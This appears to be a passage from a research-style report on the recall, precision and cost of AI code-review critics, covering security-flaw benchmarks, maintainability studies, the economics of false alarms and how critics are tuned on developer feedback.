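| Work and setting | Defective work flagged | Correct work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
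| Short functions, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short functions, eight readings, added sentence | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Scientific code, eight readings, asked about one step | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, eight readings, given the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |

A critic that flagged 16% of functions at random would catch about 16% of the bugs, so the 30.0% in the second row is nearly twice as good as chance, while the 87.7% in the last row is only about 1.3 times as good. The two scientific rows describe the same programs. In the last row, the critic saw the whole research problem and sometimes objected that a program for one step didn't solve all of it. Changing the task description removed almost half of the flags on correct code and lowered recall by much less.

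The share of bugs caught also depends on which comments count as flags. In a post hoc analysis, Dong counted every comment from another model instead of only the serious ones. The model's recall rose from 4% to 59%, and its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 34%.

The same trade-off between recall and precision appears on real pull requests. On *AACR-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 42.9% of the known issues when it received only the code change, but just 8.7% of its comments matched a known issue. When it worked as an agent that could explore the repository, it made far fewer comments. It then caught only 10.1% of the known issues, but 39.9% of its comments matched one.

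The 71.9% for Claude Opus 5 comes from a benchmark in which every pull request contains a known bug, so it doesn't show how often the critic would report bugs in correct changes. Suppose two critics each catch 72% of bugs, but one also reports a bug in every correct change and the other does so in only 5% of them. If 10 out of 100 changes each contain a bug, each critic would catch about seven of the bugs, but an approver would need to investigate reports on about 97 changes with the first critic and about 12 with the second.

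## Can AI critics find security flaws and maintainability problems?

The recall figures so far mostly cover functional bugs. Security flaws and maintainability problems are harder to notice at approval, and researchers have tested critics on them separately. In the best current test, the leading critics find about three quarters of known security flaws when they review the changes that introduced them. There is less evidence on maintainability, and most of it comes from older models.

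### Why a security flaw can pass every test

A test suite catches a flaw like the one in the `/safedir` check only if somebody thought of the attacker's input. Other flaws are even harder to find because they involve several files.

Suppose an online shop has a search box, and three files handle each search:

```python
# search_page.py
results = find_products(request.args["q"])

# catalogue.py
def find_products(word):
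    return run_query("name = '" + word + "'")

# database.py
def run_query(condition):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE " + condition)
```

Searching for `lamp` works, and so does almost any other word a tester would try. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives the condition `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every product, so it returns all of them. With a longer input, the visitor could read other tables, such as one with customers' addresses. This attack is called SQL injection.

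The last file would be safe if every condition came from the shop's own code. To find the flaw, a critic has to trace the visitor's text from the page to the query and notice that nothing on the way makes it safe. The pull request that introduces the flaw may show very little of this path. For example, if a developer replaces a fixed menu of words on the search page with a text box, the diff contains one ordinary-looking change to one file.

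Other flaws occur because a check is missing. A page might show invoice 1042 to any logged-in customer who puts that number in the address, even if the invoice isn't theirs. A test in which customers open their own invoices will still pass. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and a critic can recognise it only by working out who should be allowed to see an invoice.

### The first tests, on whole programs

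*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested an early preview of GitHub's AI reviewer by submitting deliberately vulnerable programs as pull requests. The programs contained hundreds of documented flaws, but the reviewer made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling or minor style. Some of the pull requests were unrealistically large, with around a thousand files, but the reviewer also missed SQL injection in a nine-file example, where it flagged only spelling mistakes.

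General coding agents did better that year but made many false reports. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, asked two of them to search 11 open-source web applications for vulnerabilities. According to Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, Claude Code reported 46 real vulnerabilities and Codex 21, but 86% of Claude Code's reports and 82% of Codex's were wrong. Their precision was therefore 14% and 18%. Semgrep calls the error percentages false-positive rates, but they don't measure how often the agents flagged correct code.

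Claude Code was right in 13 of its 59 reports of insecure direct object references (IDORs), but in only two of its 38 reports of SQL injection. Finding SQL injection usually requires tracing data across functions and files. Even for IDORs, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) counted 93 false reports from the models and 15 real, previously unknown flaws.

Newer models make far fewer false reports, but they still miss most flaws when they have to search a large program. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, Claude Opus 4.8 had 71% precision and 13% recall, and GPT-5.5 had 69% and 9%. Semgrep's own product, running the same Opus model, reached 44% recall with similar precision. The company attributes the gain to directing the model to more of the right places. In another comparison, limited to insecure direct object references (IDORs), Semgrep reported 60% recall for its product, 14%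 for Anthropic's Claude Security and 11% for OpenAI's Codex Security. Semgrep has an incentive to choose tests that favour its own product, but its explanation is plausible. It suggests that critics should do better on pull requests, because the diff shows them where to start.

### Reviewing the change that introduced the flaw

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested this with 265 code changes from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. All but seven of the changes had introduced a vulnerability that somebody later reported and fixed. The other seven were failed attempts to repair a flaw. Earlier security benchmarks mostly created vulnerable changes by undoing part of a later fix, so the diff centred on the faulty lines. Yang and colleagues used each original change in full,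 including unrelated edits.

The researchers confirmed most of the cases by running the same attack input on the code before the change, after the change, and after the repair, and checking that the failure appeared only in the second version. The critics received the change, its description and the whole repository, but no hint about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 judged their reports and gave credit only to those that explained how the flaw worked, because a comment on the right line can still describe the wrong problem.

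| Critic | Flaws found | Flaws correctly described in the first comment | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | 46–56% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | 45–57% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 50–58% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 47–55% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 41–48% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | 44–46% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55% | 43–46% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 20–27% | $3.33 |

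The second column of percentages gives ranges because the judge didn't always specify which comment had pointed out the flaw. An approver who reads only the first comment from one of the top four critics would learn about roughly half of the flaws.

The differences among the top four models are small enough to be due to chance. These four did better than the rest on hard cases: among flaws that only one to three of the other models found, each of the top four found about half, and the rest found between 5% and 19%. Models also improved quickly between versions. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

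All eight critics missed the same 23 flaws. Thirteen of these were logic errors, in which the program runs as written but allows something it shouldn't. On average, critics found 52% of logic errors and 73% of memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A plausible reason is that memory errors break rules that apply to every program, while logic errors break rules specific to one program.

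Recall also fell when explaining a flaw involved more files. The critics found 70% of flaws whose explanation involved one file and 38% of those involving five or more, and the gap remained among changes of similar size. In one case from Wasmtime, which runs untrusted code in isolation, a changed function expected a table's number in one numbering scheme, but an unchanged caller still supplied it in another. To earn credit, the critic had to find the caller and explain the mismatch, and a warning that the function might go out of bounds was not enough.

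### The right file and the wrong explanation

In 68% of the misses, the critic had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left a request's path pointing into memory that curl would free along with the connection. All eight critics commented on the file. Four reported a memory leak, meaning that the program never frees the memory, but the real danger was that the program would keep using the memory after freeing it. An approver who followed that comment might fix the reported leak and leave the security flaw in place.

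Such a comment may still lead a developer who investigates it to the real flaw. Yang and colleagues tested the critics without human readers, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.

Tools built for security review raised recall in one case and lowered it in another. OpenAI's Codex Security found 48% of the flaws, compared with 56% for the same model in OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by about eight percentage points, at roughly ten times the typical cost. It found six flaws that no model had found on its own, but each report that included one of them listed more than a dozen findings.

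Codex Security's lack of reports might be worthwhile if it also made fewer false ones, but the study can't show whether it did. Yang and colleagues had the critics review a repaired version of each change, and the judge never credited them with finding the removed flaw. But the judge gave credit only if the flaw was both described and present, so a critic that wrongly reported the removed flaw would have received the same verdict as one that didn't. The repaired changes could also contain real flaws that nobody had listed, so reports of other flaws weren't necessarily false. The study's recall figures, the most realistic for security review, therefore have no accompanying false-positive rate.

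A rule-based scanner can find some security flaws without an AI critic. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep's rule-based scanner to security-related pull requests written by coding agents. In the accepted pull requests from Codex, the scanner detected 29 instances of path traversal, the kind of flaw in the `/safedir` function, and it detected nothing in the rejected ones. Some of these detections may be false alarms, but a team that ran the scanner before approval could have checked them.

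### An old bug next to the change

A critic that reads the code around a change can also find older flaws. A developer was restructuring the encryption code of TrueNAS, an operating system for storage servers, when Anthropic's AI reviewer found an old bug that wiped the key cache. The cause was a type mismatch, which people can easily miss because both values look right. For example, a program that stores a key under the number 7 and later looks for the text "7" may fail to find it.

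Tests for the new code might not have exposed the bug, since it was outside the change. The bug may have threatened access to data more than the data's secrecy, and Anthropic doesn't say whether an attacker could have exploited it.

Whether a reviewer finds such bugs depends partly on its design. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gave small, older models only the changed lines and the function around them. In a check of five changes, it commented only on the changed lines. That keeps comments relevant to the author's work, but a tool like this would probably have missed the TrueNAS bug. The TrueNAS case shows that a reviewer can find an old flaw near a change, but nobody seems to have counted how often current reviewers do.

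### Audits of code already in use

The most dramatic security results of 2026 come from audits, in which people and models search software that is already running. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports one such audit of 25 projects, which found protections that had been silently disabled. Because audits examine code that people approved long ago, they don't show whether a critic would have caught the same flaws at approval, when it would have had one change to read and perhaps a few minutes to read it.

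In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that had been in its code for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). With one of them, if a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which allowed an attacker to run code on the server. An ordinary test would almost never reach the limit at that moment.

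People had seen signs of this problem before AI found it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024, while fixing an issue from a human audit. The security team suspected that attackers might exploit the problem but couldn't find a way to do it. The team also couldn't agree on a fix, since each option risked breaking other software, and the work stalled.

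In August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, 12 days after starting an audit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the flaw behind it on the same day, and fixing it became the PHP Foundation's top priority. For this flaw, the audits mainly proved that an old suspicion was serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model.

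Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models, has produced far more reports than fixes. Two sets of counts from November 2 describe its work on open-source software:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Of those, confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| **Entries in the public ledger** | **7,349** |
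| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The upper rows come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger figures come from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which Poireault (2026) summarises in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

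Of the roughly 5,100 flaws in the ledger that had reached maintainers, about 4% were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. That is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Even the 4% figure is probably too low, because VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products.

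VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are harder to dismiss. Of the reviewed candidates, 94% were valid. But when VulnCheck wrote, the maintainer of curl had published 34 of the project's reports and assessed 25, and he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. The two results may cover different kinds of report, because Anthropic had begun sending unverified findings to maintainers who asked for them. A maintainer can also accept that a bug is real but decide that it isn't a security flaw.

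The main obstacle is now checking the reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as limited by how many findings its staff can validate. Reports may be easier to check when the critic comments before a merge, because they reach a developer who is already working on the code and remembers what it is meant to do.

### No test for good structure

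Somebody can test for a security flaw objectively by trying the attack, but there is no comparable check for maintainability problems. *Checkstyle+* (2025) attributes code-level technical debt to practices that slow later work, such as overly complex logic, inadequate documentation and inconsistent style.

Refactoring improves the structure of code without changing its behaviour. The versions before and after a refactoring should pass the same tests, so a critic can't use the results to judge which is better. A critic that learns only from test results gets no reward for a good comment about structure.

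Suppose one function calculates an order's price, saves the order and emails the customer. It works, but a developer who wants to change the email has to edit the same function that calculates the price. If a comment above the function gives the price unit as euros when the code uses cents, the program still runs correctly, but the next developer may believe the comment. A test suite's results cover only the tests it contains, so they don't reveal missing ones. Tools can list the lines that no test runs, but they can't determine whether the tests that run the other lines check the right thing.

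A program can find matching passages of code, but whether the duplication is a defect depends on future changes. If a shop gives students and pensioners the same 10% discount, merging the two calculations saves a few lines now but causes trouble when the shop changes only one of the discounts.

### What 739 review comments show

When there is no objective answer, researchers compare critics with human reviewers. For *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) read 739 comments that people had made on pull requests in 40 open-source projects. They kept the 447 that asked for an improvement. More than half of these asked for refactoring, and others concerned bugs, documentation or tests. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 Turbo separately review each file that people had commented on.

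ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases (10%). The total rises to 103 (23%) if it includes comments that identified the same kind of issue in the same place but were vague or proposed a different solution. For refactoring alone, ChatGPT made the same recommendation in 8% of cases.

ChatGPT missed some problems that could be caught without knowledge of the wider project. In one change, a developer replaced a value of type `Time` with one of type `Duration` but left the word `TIME` in its name. The human reviewer suggested renaming it, but ChatGPT didn't comment. In another, a new check guaranteed that a value wasn't empty, so the next line no longer had to handle that case. The reviewer pointed this out, but ChatGPT missed it despite having both lines. Giving ChatGPT more of the surrounding files lowered the number of matches.

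ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had said. The researchers examined 292 of them:

| Judgement | Comments |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 |
| Not meaningful | 68 |
| Too general to act on | 86 |
| Impossible to judge without knowing the project | 23 |

The meaningful comments make up 39% of the sample, or 43% of those the researchers could judge. If the sample is representative, ChatGPT raised about 470 worthwhile points that the human reviewers hadn't, slightly more than the 447 the humans raised. One comment pointed out a real bug in code that was meant to shorten two long pieces of text but stored the shortened version of the second in place of the first. However, developers would have had to read about 720 other comments to find the worthwhile ones.

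As in other benchmarks built on human comments, the 10% measures agreement with reviewers, not the share of problems found. GPT-4 did much better in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, where it caught 42% of planted issues, most of them about maintainability. But researchers chose those issues and planted them in small programs. Crupi and colleagues' study used comments that real reviewers had thought worth writing, and ChatGPT missed most of them.

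The judgements are uncertain because the two researchers who made them disagreed on about 20% of the additional comments before discussing them, and neither worked on the projects. ChatGPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and it couldn't search the repository, for example to find an existing function that the new code duplicates. Current AI reviewers can, so they would probably do better, but there seems to be no comparable study of a 2026 model.

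### Does ignoring the comments cost anything later?

A maintainability comment is in effect a prediction that the code will be harder to change later. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI critics' predictions come true. The available studies cover related questions.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) provides the closest evidence on maintainability. It examined 465 pull requests written by coding agents and tested whether CodeHealth, a quality score originally calibrated on how hard code is for people to maintain, also predicts how many tokens AI agents use to review and fix a change. The existing code's score was associated with token use after the researchers allowed for the size of the change. This supports the idea that poorly structured code takes more tokens to work on, even when no person reads it. But the score comes from a fixed metric rather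 than a critic's comments, and the study measured the tokens used to handle one pull request, not to change the code months later.

Other work measures technical debt through what happens to pull requests. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) uses the amount of rework on pull requests as a proxy for technical debt, and the number of reviews as a proxy for the effort to contain it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the quality and later maintenance of code from five coding agents. Neither paper tests whether a reviewer's comments pointed to the code that later needed rework or maintenance.

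To test whether a critic's maintainability comments make later changes faster, researchers could hide a random half of the comments from developers and compare how long later changes take in each group. Tracking the files that critics complain about wouldn't be enough, because files that developers change constantly would collect more comments and more maintenance work even if the comments were worthless. Until somebody runs the experiment, a team that acts on such comments is relying on the judgement that cleaner code will be easier to change, as it does with a human reviewer.

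## What do false alarms and nitpicks cost?

A false alarm takes time to disprove and makes people less likely to read the next comment carefully. A nitpick takes time too, even though it is true. Recall doesn't measure either of these harms, so a critic can catch more bugs than another and still leave a team worse off.

### Pricing a comment

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI put these costs into a rule for choosing which comments their reviewer should post. They want comments that maximize this quantity:

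P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They give no values for the losses, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that catching a real bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and each false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. If a comment has probability *p* of being correct, its expected value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), or 70*p* − 15. With these values, a comment saves time on average when *p* is above 15/70, or about 21%, so a developer can benefit even if nearly four in five comments are wrong.

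Even if a nitpick that saves 2 minutes is 95% likely to be right, its expected value is 1.9 − 5 − 0.5, a loss of 3.6 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that stylistic comments can have negative value even when they are technically correct.

The break-even probability depends heavily on how much a correct comment would save:

| Time saved if the comment is correct | Probability needed to break even |
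|---|---|
| 2 minutes | none is high enough |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |
| 100 hours | 0.25% |

Whether a comment is worth posting also depends on how long it takes to check. If the developer can check the nitpick in one minute instead of five, posting it saves a net 0.4 minutes. A failing input or a ready-made fix can therefore make a comment worth posting when it otherwise wouldn't be.

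The formula counts checking separately, so the cost of a false alarm covers any other damage it does. For example, a developer may believe the comment and change code that worked. *ConceptRM* (2026), a paper on filtering AI review comments, warns that false comments often sound authoritative. Junior developers may accept them blindly, while senior developers must work hard to disprove them.

The other kind is lost trust, which developers know well from older security scanners. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews the literature on scanners that look for vulnerabilities without running the code. More than two thirds of the papers it covers mention false positives as a recurring problem. A developer who spends hours on a report that turns out to be wrong may trust the tool less afterwards. OpenAI's formula has no separate term for this effect.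 It values each comment separately, although a bad comment can lower the value of later good ones.

### When most changes are correct

A critic's comments are less likely to reach the 21% threshold when few changes are defective. Suppose a critic has 30% recall and a 16% false-positive rate, which are Dong's figures for eight readings of short functions. If a team uses it to review 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, it flags 15 of the defective changes and 152 of the 950 correct ones. Only 15 of its 167 flags are right, a precision of 9%.

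If each flag is one comment and takes the time given above, catching the real bugs saves the team 900 minutes, but checking and false alarms take 2,355, a net loss of about 24 hours. The same critic would break even if about 13% of the changes were defective.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* provides the data for the same calculation on a newer critic. Two of its authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool. In the study, Claude models reviewed 90 patches (proposed code fixes) for the web framework Django that AI agents had written and that had passed the standard tests. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches (53% recall) and 2 of the 35 correct ones (a false-positive rate of about 6%).

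Thirty-five correct patches are too few to fix the false-positive rate precisely, though. The usual 95% margin of error runs from about 2% to 19%, which makes a large difference to the team with 1,000 changes:

| Critic | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Effect on the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% recall, 16% false positives | 15 | 152 | 9% | 24 hours lost |
| Opus 5.5, 2% false positives | 26 | 15 | 64% | 20 hours gained |
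| Opus 5.5, 6% false positives (as measured) | 26 | 54 | 33% | 11 hours gained |
| Opus 5.5, 19% false positives | 26 | 177 | 13% | 20 hours lost |

The measured rate suggests that the newer critic would save time, but the study can't rule out that it would lose time. Benchmarks tend to include many defective items and few correct ones, which makes recall easier to measure than the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate often matters more for a team whose changes are mostly correct.

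Code from AI agents may be defective more than 5% of the time. The paper reports that stronger tests rejected 16.7% of the Django patches that had passed the standard tests. At that defect rate, about 65% of Opus's flags would be right, and 91% of the patches it accepted would be correct, compared with 83% with no critic.

The labels behind these figures are uncertain. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. In most of the false alarms, the Claude models objected to something that the project's official fix also did. A team might still have found some of those objections worth discussing.

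### Longer or shorter critiques

A critic's designers can trade recall for precision without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their work on CriticGPT that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. To control this balance, they used Force Sampling Beam Search, which builds a critique piece by piece, with each piece quoting a passage of code and then commenting on it.

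1. The search inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to choose a passage and comment on it. The model writes four versions.
2. The reward model, which predicts how highly raters would rank a critique, scores the four versions. The search keeps the best two.
3. The search reopens each of these two critiques, inserts the marker again, and has the model write four continuations of each. It keeps the best two of the eight.
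4. The search repeats the third step twice more. The four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest total of reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The length modifier is the setting that the designers can change. Suppose that three of the 28 critiques have these scores (the numbers are invented, and bold marks the winner):

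| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

The search picks the short critique that the reward model scores highest when there is no bonus for length, but a large bonus makes it pick the longest critique despite its low score.

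McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Raters found the longer critiques more comprehensive, but those critiques also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive too, but they never reached high precision, and even at the shortest setting they averaged four highlights.

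Precision on this curve is less certain than recall, because raters agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. The length modifier adds the same bonus for a comment about a variable name as for one about a security hole, so only the reward score can rank the more important comment higher.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve was best for training models. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each point and train a model on each set, which was too expensive. Most of their published results use the setting with four highlights, but they had no evidence that it was the best.

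OpenAI's team chose to accept somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer in return for comments that developers would trust, because people bypass a tool that is too noisy (Trębacz et al., 2025). Developers can adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

A better critic can improve both recall and precision. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the repository, scored higher than GPT-5 on both. In the Django study, Opus caught 18 wrong patches at low effort and 29 at medium effort, with two false alarms at each level. The extra effort cost about five cents per review, far less than the cost of the developer time at stake. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also caught more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but its false alarms rose from two to seven, then fell to four at high effort.

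### How developers respond to the comments

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers made on 341 open-source Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved when somebody on the project marked its discussion as resolved. Developers resolved 73% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67% from Cursor and 55% from OpenAI's Codex.

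Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that marking a discussion as resolved doesn't prove the comment was useful. They also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but left the discussion open, so an unresolved comment isn't necessarily a false alarm. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Developers dismissed only 11 comments as having little value.

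In these discussions, the reviewers' most common failing was not knowing what the team intended. A comment can describe the code correctly and still waste time, for example by warning that an alert disappears late when the team intended the delay. Nitpicks are probably more common than the 11 dismissals suggest, because developers replied to only 7% of the unresolved comments, and few people bother to answer a nitpick.

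The comments that developers acted on were shorter, averaging 617 characters compared with 807 for the rest, but the two groups overlapped so much that the difference has little practical importance. A ready-made code change mattered more, as developers acted on 75% of comments that included one and 65% of those that didn't. This fits the cost formula, since a suggested change saves the developer some work.

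In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (MSR 2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues argue that noisy comments contribute to abandoned work. They studied pull requests from a dataset of work by AI coding agents. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. The researchers also examined 98 pull requests that only bots had reviewed and that were closed without merging. In 59 of them (60%), at most 30% of the comments raised a substantial issue, such as a crash, a security flaw or a maintainability problem. The average share of such comments was below 60% for 12 of the 13 bots.

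These figures are weak evidence that noise caused the projects to abandon the work. The researchers did not calculate the same share for the merged pull requests, which may have had equally noisy comments. A pull request that no person commented on may also have been unwanted. The researchers identified substantial comments by searching for keywords, so a useful comment that contained none of them would have counted as noise. Some of the bots were conventional scanners rather than AI critics.

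The survey that Murphy-Hill and three co-authors ran in July and August 2026 asked developers directly about their problems with AI review comments:

| Problem | Developers who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| Comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
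| Comments were difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

More developers complained about length and nitpicks than about inaccuracy. A company that measures only whether its reviewer's comments are accurate would therefore overlook much of what annoys its users. Missed issues were the most common complaint, even though developers can complain only about the misses they know of. This suggests a critic that comments less wouldn't satisfy everybody.

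The survey partly supports OpenAI's concern about trust. One developer said an early review bot was "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". About 45% of respondents said that, at least half the time, authors did not engage with AI comments. But only 4% said they mostly ignored the AI comments on changes they reviewed, and 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Most of these developers seem to put up with the noise.

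### Rare failures and immediate reactions

A preference for precision is harder to justify when a few defects do far more damage than the rest. If a failure would take 100 hours to repair, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 60 minutes, as much as from the ordinary bug in the first example.

The 1% can arise in two ways. A comment may correctly describe a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing the failure. That comment is worth 55 minutes after subtracting 5 minutes for checking. Alternatively, a comment may have a 1% chance of being right about a flaw that would certainly cause the failure. That comment is worth 60 − 5 − 9.9, or about 45 minutes. Both comments are worth posting under OpenAI's formula.

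OpenAI's argument about trust is a good reason to hold back the second kind of comment. Ninety-nine out of 100 such comments would be false alarms, and few developers would read far enough to reach the real one. They might also start to ignore the critic's other comments, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

The first kind of comment is true and describes the kind of hidden defect that critics are meant to catch. But a developer who ignores it will usually see nothing go wrong. If the critic's makers judge comments by whether the developer changed the code before merging, they will count the ignored comment as unwanted. A critic tuned on such reactions may therefore learn to stop warning about rare but serious failures. This is an inference from how companies tune their reviewers, and nobody appears to have measured whether it happens.

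The software company Atlassian tunes its reviewer in a way that could have this effect. A language model writes the comments, and a smaller model decides which ones to post. Atlassian trained the smaller model on more than 53,000 comments, each labelled by whether the author later changed the line. A comment that the author ignored counted as a bad example, whatever the reason. The smaller model reads only the comment, not the code, so it can't check whether a warning is true. It can learn only what kinds of comments tend to lead authors to make changes. Atlassian says its earlier, simpler filters had improved precision but reduced recall.

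Greptile's *How to Make LLMs Shut Up* describes a filter that blocks any new comment that closely resembles at least three that developers have voted down, unless it also resembles three that they have voted up. Within two weeks of Greptile introducing the filter, the share of its comments that developers addressed rose from 19% to over 55%. The filter works because most nitpicks fall into a few groups. But it could also block a true warning about two operations colliding if the warning closely resembles three speculative ones that developers rejected.

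Cloudflare gets a similar result without training by telling its reviewers not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. That rule probably removes many useless comments, but it could also exclude a rare, 100-hour failure, because that depends on unlikely conditions too.

The comments that Cynthia and colleagues studied indirectly support the inference. Developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional defects and 74% of those about maintainability and documentation. They were also somewhat less likely to act on comments that described a "what if" situation, which is how a critic would normally explain a rare failure. Rewarding a critic for resolved comments would therefore slightly favor comments about names and documentation over those about defects. However, the differences are small and may have other causes. Comments about defects could be wrong more often,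 and Cursor and Codex, which wrote mostly about defects, had lower resolution rates.

Some evidence also goes against the inference. Zhao reports that the addressed rate of Cursor's Bugbot rose even as it found more bugs, so tuning on that rate doesn't necessarily make a critic quieter overall. But Zhao doesn't separate the bugs by severity or by how often they cause harm. Zhao also treats every unaddressed bug report as a false positive, which doesn't fit what Cynthia and colleagues found in the replies they read.

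In April 2026, Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced that Bugbot would also turn developers' feedback into rules for future reviews. Votes against a comment can teach it to stop making similar ones. Comments from human reviewers can teach it to look for problems it missed. This should partly protect recall, but not for latent defects that the human reviewers also missed.

Trębacz and colleagues offer the only evidence here about what happens after code is merged. They say fewer merged changes at OpenAI have needed bug fixes, which suggests that their precise reviewer is useful. But they give no figures, and the comparison doesn't show whether a reviewer that posted more comments would have prevented more failures.

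Companies could test the inference with data they may already have. A company would log the comments its filter suppressed and check a year or two later how many described bugs that needed fixing. It would also need to record the hours lost to each bug, because one 100-hour failure among thousands of suppressed nitpicks would barely change the average.

A critic that runs the code and posts only what it confirms can avoid most of the 99 false alarms without losing the real bug. Running the code doesn't help with true warnings about rare events, because showing that a failure is possible doesn't make a developer any more likely to act on it. For such warnings, a team could exempt severe, confirmed findings from any filter based on developers' reactions. Greptile says its product always shows critical issues, whatever else it learns to suppress. Such an exemption works only if the critic can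 identify critical issues.

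## Do critics share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code?

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In tests on code, though, the critic's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence from the model that wrote the code, and few experiments separate the two effects.

### What overlapping misses cost

Suppose two readers check the same work. One misses a given defect with probability *m₁* and the other with probability *m₂*. If their misses have correlation *r*, both miss the defect with probability

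*m₁* × *m₂* + *r* × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

If two readers miss defects independently, the share that both miss is the product of their individual miss rates. That share grows as their misses become more correlated. For example, if each reader misses half of the defects, both miss 25% when the correlation is 0. A correlation of 0.6 adds 0.6 × 25 percentage points, so both miss 40%.

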